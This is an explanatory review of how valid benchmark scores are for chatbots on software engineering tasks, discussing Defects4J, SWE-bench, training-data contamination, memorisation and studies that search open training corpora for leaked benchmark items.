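# Construct and external validity of evaluating general-purpose chatbots on software engineering tasks

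## What does it mean for a test of a chatbot on software tasks to be valid?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a language model that its maker offers for any kind of request. Many of those requests concern software, and researchers and AI companies want to know how well the models handle them. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 291 software engineering benchmarks, all released before June 2025, in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Two well-known collections, Defects4J and SWE-bench, consist of real faults and requests from open-source programs. Anyone can download the programs, bug reports and fixes, including companies gathering text to train a model.

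A score is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. If a chatbot repairs 40 of 100 bugs, people will conclude that it can repair bugs and that it would do about as well on other programs. Either conclusion can be wrong even when the count is right.

### How a model learns code

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Older models have millions and the ones behind chatbots have billions. The developer sets them in a process called pre-training. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, cut into small pieces (tokens), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is the loss:

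loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Developers repeat this over enormous collections of text. *Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2024) lists Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow among the sources. GitHub hosts the code of many open-source projects, and Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers.

The loss does not distinguish skill from recall. A model can lower its loss on a page of Java by learning how Java works or by memorizing the page, but only the first will help it with Java it has never seen.

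Some models then go through a second round of training for one job, known as fine-tuning. The researcher picks the examples and can keep the test questions out of them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, fine-tuned CodeLlama, an openly available model for code, on problem reports from 37 Python projects, each paired with the change that resolved it. They collected 19,000 such pairs and trained on about 10,000 after leaving out the longest. They then tested the fine-tuned model, SWE-Llama, on 12 projects that were not among the 37.

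That separation is not quite complete. CodeLlama had already been trained on public code before Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned it. Sallou and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning a model on one project's use of a library in effect trains it for other projects that use the same library. Still, whoever fine-tunes a model knows what data they used for fine-tuning and can publish a list of it.

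Researchers outside OpenAI cannot hold out a test set from ChatGPT's training, because the company chose the training data and has not fully disclosed them. The possibility that test problems were in the training data is a practical concern, since ChatGPT-3.5 could describe individual Defects4J bugs when Sallou and colleagues asked about them.

### A bug from Defects4J

Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released *Defects4J*, a collection of 357 real bugs from five Java programs, years before there were chatbots to test. Until then, software testing researchers had often relied on bugs they planted themselves. The collection has since grown to 854 bugs from 17 projects in version 3.0.1.

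Math-70 is one of the simplest of these bugs. It is in Apache Commons Math, a library of mathematical routines, in code that finds where a function crosses zero. One version of the method `solve` takes four inputs, which are the function f, the two ends of the interval to search, and a starting guess. Its only statement calls another version of `solve`, but the programmer left f out of the call. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) shows the faulty method next to its repair, which only changes `return solve(min, max)` to `return solve(f, min, max)`.

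The history of the fix is public too. *Revision 940565* in the Apache code archive (luc, 2010), logged on 3 May 2010, appears to contain this change. Its log entry cites issue MATH-369 and a NullPointerException, the error Java raises when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. The revision also changed the solver's test file. Hipparchus, a library descended from Commons Math, still includes a test named after the issue. The test runs the solver on the sine function between 3.0 and 3.2 and checks that the answer is π.

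Every bug in Defects4J comes with at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Each bug must also have a filed issue and a fix made in a single commit, meaning one recorded change to the code. The maintainers prune that commit by hand to remove changes unrelated to the repair. Researchers receive the buggy and fixed versions of the program, together with the tests.

Researchers use the two versions in different ways. Some have a tool repair the buggy version and count the bugs for which all the tests then pass. Others have the tool locate the faulty line or write new tests. A score on Defects4J therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these tasks the tool performed.

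### A task from SWE-bench

SWE-bench specifies the task as well as the material. On GitHub, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose changes to the code in pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that the project had accepted and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded cases where the software would not install or no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded cases whose tests call functions that first appear in the fix, since nobody could be expected to guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks, including 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 11 from Flask, a smaller one.

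One of the tasks is astropy-14365. Astropy, a library for astronomers, can read tables in a format called QDP. A user complained that Astropy accepts QDP commands only in capitals, although the QDP program itself accepts either case. The issue includes a tiny file that begins `read serr 1 2` and the resulting error message. A model under test receives the issue text and the repository (the project's whole collection of code) as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch (a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add) without seeing the tests.

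The human fix, known as the gold patch, changes two lines in one file. The first change makes the pattern that recognises line types case-insensitive. The second does the same for `NO`, the format's marker for a missing value, which the issue never mentions. One test fails before the gold patch and passes after it. Eight others pass both before and after it, and must keep passing.

Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, attempted this task in 2023 and got it wrong. It found the pattern containing `READ` and rewrote it in lower case, so commands in capitals, which had always worked, stopped working. Its patch failed the new test. It also broke some of the old tests, which make up the second group and are there to catch this kind of damage.

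To score an answer, the scoring software restores the old code, adds the tests from the human pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit. The headline figure is the resolved rate:

resolved rate = (tasks in which every required test passes) ÷ (all tasks)

The median SWE-bench task has one test that must change from fail to pass and 51 that must keep passing. Gold patches average about 33 changed lines, in repositories that average 438,000 lines, so a good part of the difficulty is finding the code to change. Claude 2 did best among the models Jimenez and colleagues first tried, resolving 45 tasks (1.96%).

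That figure describes Claude 2 together with its harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, shows it the repository and collects its answer. The 2023 harness was crude. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model read them along with the issue and wrote its patch in one go. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the gold patch edits, Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%. Later harnesses let a model open files, run code and try again. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which calls a harness a "scaffold", reports results on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of them with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one named CodeR. Because the same model's score can differ tenfold between harnesses, readers should be cautious about a score reported without a description of its harness.

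The same announcement introduced SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issue descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it.

### What can be wrong with a result

Software engineering researchers took their terms for judging validity from psychology and the social sciences. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 article on psychological tests is the classic source for construct validity. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell's 1979 book on field experiments discussed it alongside internal and external validity.

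A construct is something that a study aims to measure but cannot observe directly, such as skill at repairing software. Researchers count resolved tasks as a stand-in for that skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. Suppose Jimenez and colleagues had instead counted every patch that applied to the code without an error. Claude 2 produced such a patch on 43% of the tasks but resolved fewer than 2% of them, so the count would have been a fair measure of whether a model can write a well-formed patch and a terrible measure of bug repair. The resolved rate is much better, but it is still a stand-in, because the tests may accept a faulty repair or reject a correct one, and a model may pass them by reproducing a memorized answer.

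External validity is the degree to which a result holds for projects, tasks, settings and times outside the study. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved about 16% of the tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, and none of the tasks from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. These rates are rough estimates because the samples are small, with 44 Requests tasks and 22 Seaborn tasks. Even so, a benchmark made up entirely of Requests tasks would have overestimated Claude 2's performance on Seaborn.

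Sallou and colleagues explain external and construct validity only in passing. For external validity, they ask whether results hold for unknown projects and code, which is close to the standard meaning. For construct validity, they mention training and evaluating on the same dataset. This is narrower than the standard meaning, which also covers other ways a score can fail to measure skill, such as a badly written test.

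Internal validity concerns whether the change a researcher made caused the result. Suppose a researcher reports that a new way of prompting a chatbot raised its score. Sallou and colleagues note that the company may have changed the model between the old experiment and the new one, in which case nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the prompting. Running both methods on the same version of the model would remove that doubt, but it would not show whether the score measures skill.

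Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Software tools gave varying results before chatbots existed. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* reports on jGenProg, a repair program that chooses its edits partly at random and had produced patches for 27 Defects4J bugs. In ten further runs on each bug, jGenProg found a patch every time for 18 of them, but in only a minority of runs for three. Chatbot output also varies. Sallou and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for tests of a single Defects4J method ten times, using the same request, and got between five and seven tests each time.

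Researchers can deal with unreliable results by running the experiment more often and reporting the spread, but repetition doesn't help with construct validity. A model that has memorised the gold patch for astropy-14365 can resolve that task on every run, with a fixed version and harness and in a fair comparison with other models, and still be unable to repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Good experimental practice can control the noise and isolate the causes, but for a chatbot with undisclosed training data, it leaves open the harder questions of what the score measures and for which code it holds.

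## Why does training on the test projects threaten both kinds of validity?

In a 2024 paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), Sallou and colleagues trace both validity questions to the model's training data. ChatGPT-3.5 gave detailed answers about a particular Defects4J bug, although nobody had fine-tuned it to repair Java programs. Sallou and colleagues call this "precise knowledge" and attribute it to pre-training. If they are right, a researcher who asks ChatGPT to repair such a bug, find the faulty line or write tests for the program is testing it on material it was already trained on.

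A model trained on the test projects may produce a correct patch by recalling it. The number of correct patches therefore does not measure repair skill alone, which threatens construct validity. Recall also threatens external validity, because the model may score lower on programs that were not in its training data, where it has no patch to recall.

Exposure means that a model's training data included a task, its solution or its project. When the data included the task or solution itself, researchers call this contamination or data leakage. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific training material. Exposure makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, and a model that can describe a bug may not be able to repair it. The ChatGPT conversation is therefore good evidence of exposure to something about Defects4J, possibly only to research papers that discuss the bugs,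 but it does not show that any score was too high.

To argue that training on the test projects inflates scores, Sallou and colleagues rely on an experiment by Siddiq and colleagues, in which three models wrote tests for Java code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems hosted on GitHub, the tests exercised more than 69% of the branches in the code. On SF110, a collection of Java projects from the older hosting site SourceForge, they exercised 2%. But whole projects are also much harder to test than short, self-contained functions, which may explain some of the gap, and the comparison involves neither Defects4J nor program repair. The argument gives a good reason to suspect that scores are inflated, but it doesn't establish by how much.

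### What the model may have seen

Exposure to the gold patch is the most damaging kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to avoid a database query when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's number and part of its description, but no code. It named the right file and method and produced the condition that the human programmer had added, `if username is None or password is None`. A model that can do this may pass the task with little repair skill, which directly damages construct validity. External validity suffers too, because a bug that nobody has fixed has no gold patch to recall.

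Even here, recalling the patch did not produce a correct repair. GPT-5.2 added the same lines as the human fix, and OpenAI calls its output the exact gold patch. But the model put those lines above the code that looks for the username under another field name, while the human fix puts them below it. The model's placement could lock out users whose site identifies them by e-mail address. The model might well have placed the lines correctly if it had had access to the repository.

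SWE-bench gives the model the issue text, so earlier exposure to that text matters mostly because of what comes with it. A model that can recite an issue has probably also seen the fix or the comments under the issue, where programmers often diagnose the bug. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of another Django task, produced details of both the description and the gold patch. Some issues also contain their own solution. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite for *Agentless* and found the exact patch in 4.3% of the descriptions and a complete set of steps in another 9.7%. Those tasks are easier for every model, exposed or not, which is a separate problem of construct validity.

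Later versions of the repository are harder to keep out of the training data. A model trained on a newer copy of Django has seen the repaired function in its place, and perhaps the hidden tests too, even if the developer removed the SWE-bench files. This exposure threatens construct validity much as exposure to the gold patch does, although the model has to work out what changed.

Release notes and discussion can supply facts that programming skill alone could not. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which is 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. A better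 programmer without the release notes could score lower, so this too is mainly a failure of construct validity.

Sallou and colleagues raise the overlap between projects that use the same libraries as a concern for fine-tuning. It arises in pre-training too, because many Java programs share libraries such as Log4j, Spring and Apache Commons. It is odd to call this overlap leakage in the same sense. A programmer who learned Spring at a previous job is good at Spring, and a score that reflects such knowledge still measures skill. The overlap threatens external validity, because the score may not hold at a company whose programs depend on libraries it wrote itself.

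Finally, a model may have trained on tasks in the same format as the test tasks without having seen the test tasks themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, a pattern they call shallow generalization. The detective puzzles are a weak check, because Olmo 3 did barely better than guessing on them (28% against about 24%). If the pattern holds for software, training on thousands of GitHub issues paired with their fixes could raise a model's SWE-bench score more than its skill at repair. That would threaten both construct validity and external validity,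 since the gain would not carry over to work in another form.

### How exposure changes a score

Let e be the share of a benchmark's tasks to which a model was exposed, and let s be the share it resolves within a group. The reported score is a weighted average:

score = e × s(exposed) + (1 − e) × s(unexposed)

In a hypothetical example, Model A resolves 85% of the tasks it was exposed to and 65% of the others. It was exposed to 60% of the benchmark, so its overall score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 65 = 77%. Model B resolves 85% of the tasks it was exposed to and 70% of the others, but it was exposed to only 20% of the benchmark, so its overall score is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70 = 73%.

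| | Exposed share | Exposed tasks resolved | Unexposed tasks resolved | Reported score | Inflation, if both groups are equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 85% | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| Model B | 20% | 85% | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

Inflation is the part of a score that comes from the model's exposure to the tasks. If the seen and unseen tasks are equally hard, Model A would have resolved 65% of all tasks without that exposure, so 12 of its 77 points are inflation. Model A leads the ranking by four points but trails by five on code that neither model has seen, so someone who used the ranking to choose a model for private code would pick the wrong one.

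That conclusion depends on the assumption of equal difficulty. Write s₀ for the share of the exposed tasks that the model would have resolved without exposure. Then:

inflation = e × (s(exposed) − s₀)

Nobody can observe s₀, because the exposure has already happened. Using s(unexposed) in its place gives the 12 points of inflation. But if the exposed tasks are easy and Model A would have resolved 85% of them anyway, its inflation is zero. If it would have resolved 75%, the inflation is six points. In every case the researcher sees the same 85%, 65% and 77%. The ranking is also in doubt, because if exposure helped neither model, Model A's lead on this benchmark is real.

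Exposed tasks may be easier to begin with. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items equivalent to problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The easier a problem was, the more likely they were to find an equivalent. An analyst who compared exposed and unexposed Codeforces problems would therefore find a gap in performance even if exposure had no effect.

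Comparing exposed and unexposed tasks can also understate inflation. In the MuSR experiment, the two halves gained equally, so the comparison would show no inflation when scores were inflated by about 20 points. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, training on reworded versions of half the tasks raised scores by two points on that half and seven on the unseen half. The gap between exposed and unexposed tasks can therefore be larger or smaller than the true inflation.

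The value of e depends partly on how we define exposure. *DCR* (2025), which proposes a way to measure contamination, includes a level at which a model counts as exposed if some training text is close enough in meaning to a test item, and the researcher sets the threshold. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that counts even a translated test item as contamination. A looser definition raises e but probably lowers s(exposed), because distantly related text helps less.

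The clean solution is to train the same model with and without the tasks and compare the results. Spiesberger and colleagues could do this because they fine-tuned small models whose weights anyone can download. Xia and colleagues point out that doing this for GPT-4o would mean retraining it from scratch, which no academic project can afford.

### Which kind of validity?

Researchers disagree about how to classify the validity threat from training on the test projects, and their choice affects what they accept as a solution.

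Xia and colleagues treat training on the test projects as a threat to internal validity, which concerns what caused a result. They are testing a harness, Agentless, that takes a model through fixed steps of finding the code to change, writing several patches, and choosing one with the help of tests. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, while SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model decide what to do next, resolved 18.33%. GPT-4o had the same exposure to the test projects in both harnesses, so exposure alone cannot explain a difference of almost 14 points.

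This is a good defence of the comparison, but equal exposure may not help every harness equally. Agentless first shows the model the issue and the project's file names, then asks which files look suspicious. In about 79% of tasks, GPT-4o's list included the file that needed changing. A model familiar with the project could do this well from memory, so a harness built around this step might gain more from exposure than one that makes the model search.

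Xia and colleagues also note that the SWE-bench paper reported no significant difference in GPT-4's performance between tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. This is weak support because the finding concerned GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and because even the best model at the time resolved hardly any of the tasks, which left little room for a difference to show.

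Others who choose internal validity use similar controls. *CausalRepair* (2026), which presents a method for repairing Defects4J bugs, compares all the methods on one model and adds a transformed version of the bugs. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which presents a system that answers questions about a repository, includes a baseline in which the model answers without retrieving any code. The improvement over that baseline is a fair estimate of what the system adds. None of these controls shows how well the model would do if it hadn't been trained on the test projects, though researchers who only want to compare methods may not need to know that.

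Anyone making a claim about the model itself needs to know whether it trained on the test projects. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) therefore treats contamination as a threat to construct validity. The models may have trained on the security reports behind the test data, so their correct answers may reflect memorisation. Running a second model on the same data would not help, because it may have trained on those reports too.

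*LLMs for Generation of Architectural Components* (2025) classifies training on the test projects as a threat to external validity and concludes that the study has no way to reduce it, since the repositories it used are public. This classification suggests testing on other code, but adding more GitHub projects is not enough because they may have been in the training data too.

Contamination is hard to assign to a single kind of validity. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) places it under internal validity. Under construct validity, the paper lists shortcuts that let a model pass a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test, and a memorised patch is surely one of those. The paper also acknowledges that software engineers dispute the whole validity framework, partly because sections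 on threats to validity so often read like "laundry-lists".

It is sensible to start from the claim being made. Xia and colleagues can defend "our harness is better than SWE-agent" without settling how much GPT-4o has memorized, but they would need to settle that to defend "GPT-4o can resolve a third of real issues". Sallou and colleagues are concerned with claims of the second kind, for which their classification is right.

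A third response is to mention the problem and dismiss it. Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, gave ChatGPT 130 questions from Stack Overflow and judged its answers better than the best human ones in 97 cases. ChatGPT also revised Java files correctly in 22 of 48 maintenance tasks. The questions and files were all public before ChatGPT's training cutoff in September 2021. Kabir and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated ChatGPT but consider the effect insignificant, because 570 GB of training data would contain so much other and conflicting material.

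They offer no measurement to support this, and the reasoning is doubtful. How well a model remembers a text depends on how often the text recurs as well as on the size of the collection around it. Kabir and colleagues used discussions that programmers had cited in the code of 357 GitHub projects, and such discussions are likely to appear on the web many times. The 26 failed maintenance tasks show that exposure doesn't guarantee success, but not how many of the 22 successes depended on it.

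*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) examined 177 ICSE papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran experiments with language models. Only 58 of them (32.8%) discussed contamination as a threat, though the share rose from 18.8% in 2023 to 42.2% in 2025.

### Is familiarity part of the ability?

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that much of this exposure is not a flaw. People use chatbots to work on Django, and a model that has learned how Django is organised will serve them better. An employer would not count a programmer's five years on the project against her. On this view, a score that excluded the benefit of exposure would understate how useful the model is.

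The reply is right about some kinds of exposure and wrong about others. Imagine a model that resolves 85% of tasks when it has seen the fix, 72% of new issues in projects it has seen, and 65% of issues in projects it has never seen, with all the tasks equally hard. Django's maintainers should expect 72%, and the seven points above 65% are a real benefit to them. A bank with private code should expect 65%. Hardly anyone should expect 85%, because the bugs in that group already have published fixes. (A company stuck on an old release might want one of those fixes copied across. That is useful work, but it is a poor test of bug repair.)

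The `edit_only` case falls on the wrong side of this line. Knowing what Django 4.1 contains helps someone who builds a website with it. But the benchmark task was to write part of that version before it existed, and a programmer working on the next version of Django has no release notes to consult.

Familiarity with popular libraries carries over to private programs that use them, much more than familiarity with a single project does. Django alone supplies 37% of the tasks in SWE-bench, so a model that is unusually good at Django will have a higher overall score, but the bank will get little of the benefit.

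So whether familiarity should count depends on which code the claim is about, and a study should name that code. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark built from public repositories, partly does this. It presents its scores as a measure of performance on public repository tasks, not as contamination-free estimates of generalisation. That excludes the bank's private code, but a reader could still assume that the scores apply to the next issue in those same repositories, for which nobody has yet written a solution.

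## How much benchmark material is found in training data that can be inspected?

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for benchmark tasks. The Stack is a collection of more than 6 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages, gathered from public GitHub repositories between 2015 and 2022. StarCoder, an open model from 2023, was trained on about 800 gigabytes of this code. The Pile is an older collection of general text with a large GitHub portion.

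Searching The Stack shows directly what StarCoder was exposed to. It gives only a hint about ChatGPT's training data, though any company that gathers public code will probably collect many of the same repositories. Even for StarCoder, a match shows that the model was exposed to the material, but not that it memorised it.

### Searching for copies of the tasks

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) report the largest search of this kind in *LessLeak-Bench*. They searched for about 109,000 samples from 83 software engineering benchmarks in the 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files in StarCoder's training data. Checking every sample against every file in its language would take 1.7 trillion comparisons, so they needed a faster method.

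The shortcut rests on a simple measure of overlap. Split each text into pairs of neighbouring tokens, and call the two sets of pairs A and B. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of pairs in both texts divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

In the Math-70 bug from Defects4J, the faulty line is `return solve(min, max)`. With punctuation ignored, it contains the pairs "return solve", "solve min" and "min max". The repaired line, `return solve(f, min, max)`, contains "return solve", "solve f", "f min" and "min max". The lines share two of five distinct pairs in total, so J = 2/5 = 0.4.

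MinHash estimates J without comparing the full lists. A hash function turns each pair into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same pair. Suppose it gives "return solve" 17, "solve min" 42, "min max" 8, "solve f" 61 and "f min" 30. MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each line, which is 8 for both, so the lines match. With another hash function, "solve min" might get the smallest number, and the lines would not match. Each of the five pairs is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the lines match only if one of the two shared pairs gets it, so the chance of a match is 2/5, the same as J. The share of matches across a hundred hash functions is a good estimate of J.

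Locality-sensitive hashing then selects which texts to compare. The software might divide the hundred numbers into 20 bands of five and compare two texts only if all five numbers match in at least one band. The probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is about 97% when J is 0.7, 19% when J is 0.4 and less than 1% when J is 0.2. So the software skips almost all the unrelated texts and misses few of the close ones.

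Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at J = 0.7, which produced about 6,700 suspicious pairs (they give the number as both 6,643 and 6,691). Eight experienced programmers then labelled the pairs by hand, with two judging each pair and a third settling disagreements. They counted exact copies as duplicates, along with code that did the same thing with small changes, such as renamed variables. Only 1,950 pairs were real duplicates. In one set of Java code reviews, all 1,330 pairs that the software had flagged were false alarms.

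On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark had leaked into the training data, compared with 2.8% of a Java benchmark and 0.7% of a C/C++ benchmark. Zhou and colleagues call these rates minimal. But the averages give every benchmark the same weight, and a few outliers account for much of them. QuixBugs, a set of 40 small faulty programs, had leaked completely because The Stack contains a copy of the whole benchmark. Without QuixBugs, the Python average would be about 2%. BigCloneBench, which tests whether a tool can spot duplicated code, had leaked by 55.7%, nearly all of it through one repository.

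The leakage rate was 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified (53 of 500 tasks), 8.7% for the full SWE-bench, and only 0.4% for Defects4J (two of 483 bugs). The paper also lists 10.8% for APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, but this is an error, since 108 leaked problems out of 10,000 is 1.1%.

All these rates are probably too low, because the method compares whole samples with whole files. For example, a training file with 1,000 distinct token pairs might contain an exact copy of a benchmark function with 50. The similarity would be 50/1,000 = 0.05, far below the threshold, so the software would not flag the copy.

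### Searching for whole projects

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured overlap more broadly, by checking how many of a benchmark's source repositories are in each of three versions of The Stack. The share was 80% in every version for Defects4J and between 83% and 92% for SWE-bench Lite. It was still between 39% and 61% for GitBug-Java, a 2023 benchmark that its makers built from recent bugs to avoid overlap with training data.

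The collection can include a repository without the fix if programmers wrote the fix later, so Ramos and colleagues also measured how familiar nine open models were with the repaired files. Their first measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the pre-training loss divided by the number of tokens.

If a model gives the four tokens of a line probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 0.12. If it gives them 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the NLL is 0.83. A low NLL means the model predicted the text well, perhaps because it had trained on it.

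The second measure, 5-gram accuracy, is the share of starting points in a file from which the model produces the next five tokens exactly. In the repaired Math-70 file, a model given everything through `return` would have to continue with `solve`, `(`, `f`, `,` and `min`. Writing `solve(min, max)` instead would count as a miss.

Every model scores above zero even on new code, because much code is predictable. Ramos and colleagues therefore used files from GitHub projects that first appeared in 2024 as a baseline.

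| Model | Code | 5-gram accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi (2022) | Defects4J | 82% | 0.15 |
| codegen-multi (2022) | New Java projects | 48% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | Defects4J | 51% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | New Java projects | 41% | 1.03 |

Codegen-multi, an early code model from Salesforce, has clearly memorised parts of Defects4J. When Ramos and colleagues gave it the start of one repaired method, it reproduced the next dozen lines exactly, including the comments.

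Llama 3.1, a later general model from Meta, showed what Ramos and colleagues call limited signs of leakage. They suggest that it memorised less because it trained on at least 15 times as many tokens. That is plausible, but the evidence that leakage was limited is weaker than it sounds. The NLL of Llama 3.1 70B on Defects4J is half its value on new Java code. The 5-gram measure can also miss memorised text. In one case, an extra line break made an otherwise correct answer count as a failure. The 70B model sometimes reproduced parts of a solution from very little context.

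Some of the familiarity could have causes other than training on the repaired files. A repaired file usually differs from the faulty one by only a few lines, so a model that saw only the faulty version would also find most of the repaired one predictable. The new projects may also be written in a less conventional style than Apache's libraries.

Zhou and colleagues already knew which tasks had leaked, so they could check how well such measures identify them. They ranked 1,300 samples, half of them leaked, by StarCoder's perplexity, which is e raised to the NLL. Among the samples with the lowest perplexity, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, which is no better than picking at random. The samples came from many benchmarks and three languages, which differ in how predictable they are, and this may have hidden the effect of exposure. Low NLL across a whole benchmark is reasonable evidence that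 a model has been exposed to the benchmark's projects, but a single task's NLL is a poor guide to whether that task should be removed.

### Why the counts disagree

The two estimates of how much of SWE-bench has leaked, a tenth and more than four fifths, differ mainly because they measure different things, although the studies also used slightly different subsets of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues counted a task only if they found a near-identical text, while Ramos and colleagues counted whole repositories. Under the second method, once Django is in The Stack, every Django task comes from an exposed project, even if the collected copy is older than the fix.

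Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found over 85% of the repositories that six bug-fixing benchmarks draw on in the second version of The Stack. They also report that more than half of the fixes are still in those projects' code. The share of tasks whose fix is in the data probably lies between these two figures.

Counts for short programming problems disagree just as much. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They slid a window the length of the solution through each training file, so they could find a function copied into a long file. For the 500 closest matches, they also ran Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of code and ignores the names in it. They counted a solution as seen if either method gave a perfect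 score. In The Stack, 18.9% of HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of MBPP solutions met this standard, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found 1.8% and 0.4% in the same collection.

Riddell and colleagues' figures include some false positives. For example, Dolos gave a perfect score to a match between a function that counts the positive numbers in a list and one that counts the values of zero or less.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for benchmark questions instead of answers. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, and cut each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its stretches appeared word for word. By this standard, 0.2% of SWE-bench questions were contaminated in web pages from early 2025 and none in older collections. The search did not cover the fixes, so these rates are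 little evidence of whether a model has seen them.

At the other extreme, Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training text as a match if it posed the same task as a benchmark problem, or a more general version of it, even if the wording differed. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its pre-training data, and found matches for every MBPP problem and 76% of the Codeforces problems.

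| Search | Training data | What counts as a match | Share of MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The Stack | A near-identical text, confirmed by hand | 0.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Web pages, early 2025 | Most of the question, word for word | 1.0–1.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile | A full match with the solution's text or structure | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack | A full match with the solution's text or structure | 20.8% |
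| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's data | A text that poses the same or a more general task | 100% |

*MHPP* (2024) reports a contamination rate of 65.4% for MBPP, using another detection tool, and notes that the people who wrote the problems were free to consult the internet. A contamination rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers searched for and what they counted as a match.

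A developer's assurance that it has removed benchmark tasks from its data does not show that none remain. The developers of The Stack filtered out text that matched HumanEval and MBPP, but Riddell and colleagues later found solutions to a fifth of the problems in the dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues applied filters described by several AI companies to the equivalents of benchmark tasks they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

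Benchmark material may be harder to find in newer training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the family's pre-training text. That text includes millions of programming exercises, which another model composed from random combinations of standard algorithms and snippets of real code. Some of these exercises are probably equivalent to MBPP problems, even if nobody copied the problems.

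### Did exposure raise the scores?

Zhou and colleagues compared StarCoder's Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, on leaked and non-leaked APPS problems. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 4.4% on the leaked problems and 0.9% on the rest.

This ratio is less impressive than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 45 leaked problems, of which the model solved six when given three attempts at each. The leaked problems may also have been easier, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare problems of equal difficulty. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and many of the leaked ones came from people's collections of answers to LeetCode, a site for practising job interview questions. Even if exposure caused the entire gap, it would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall score, because so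 few problems had leaked.

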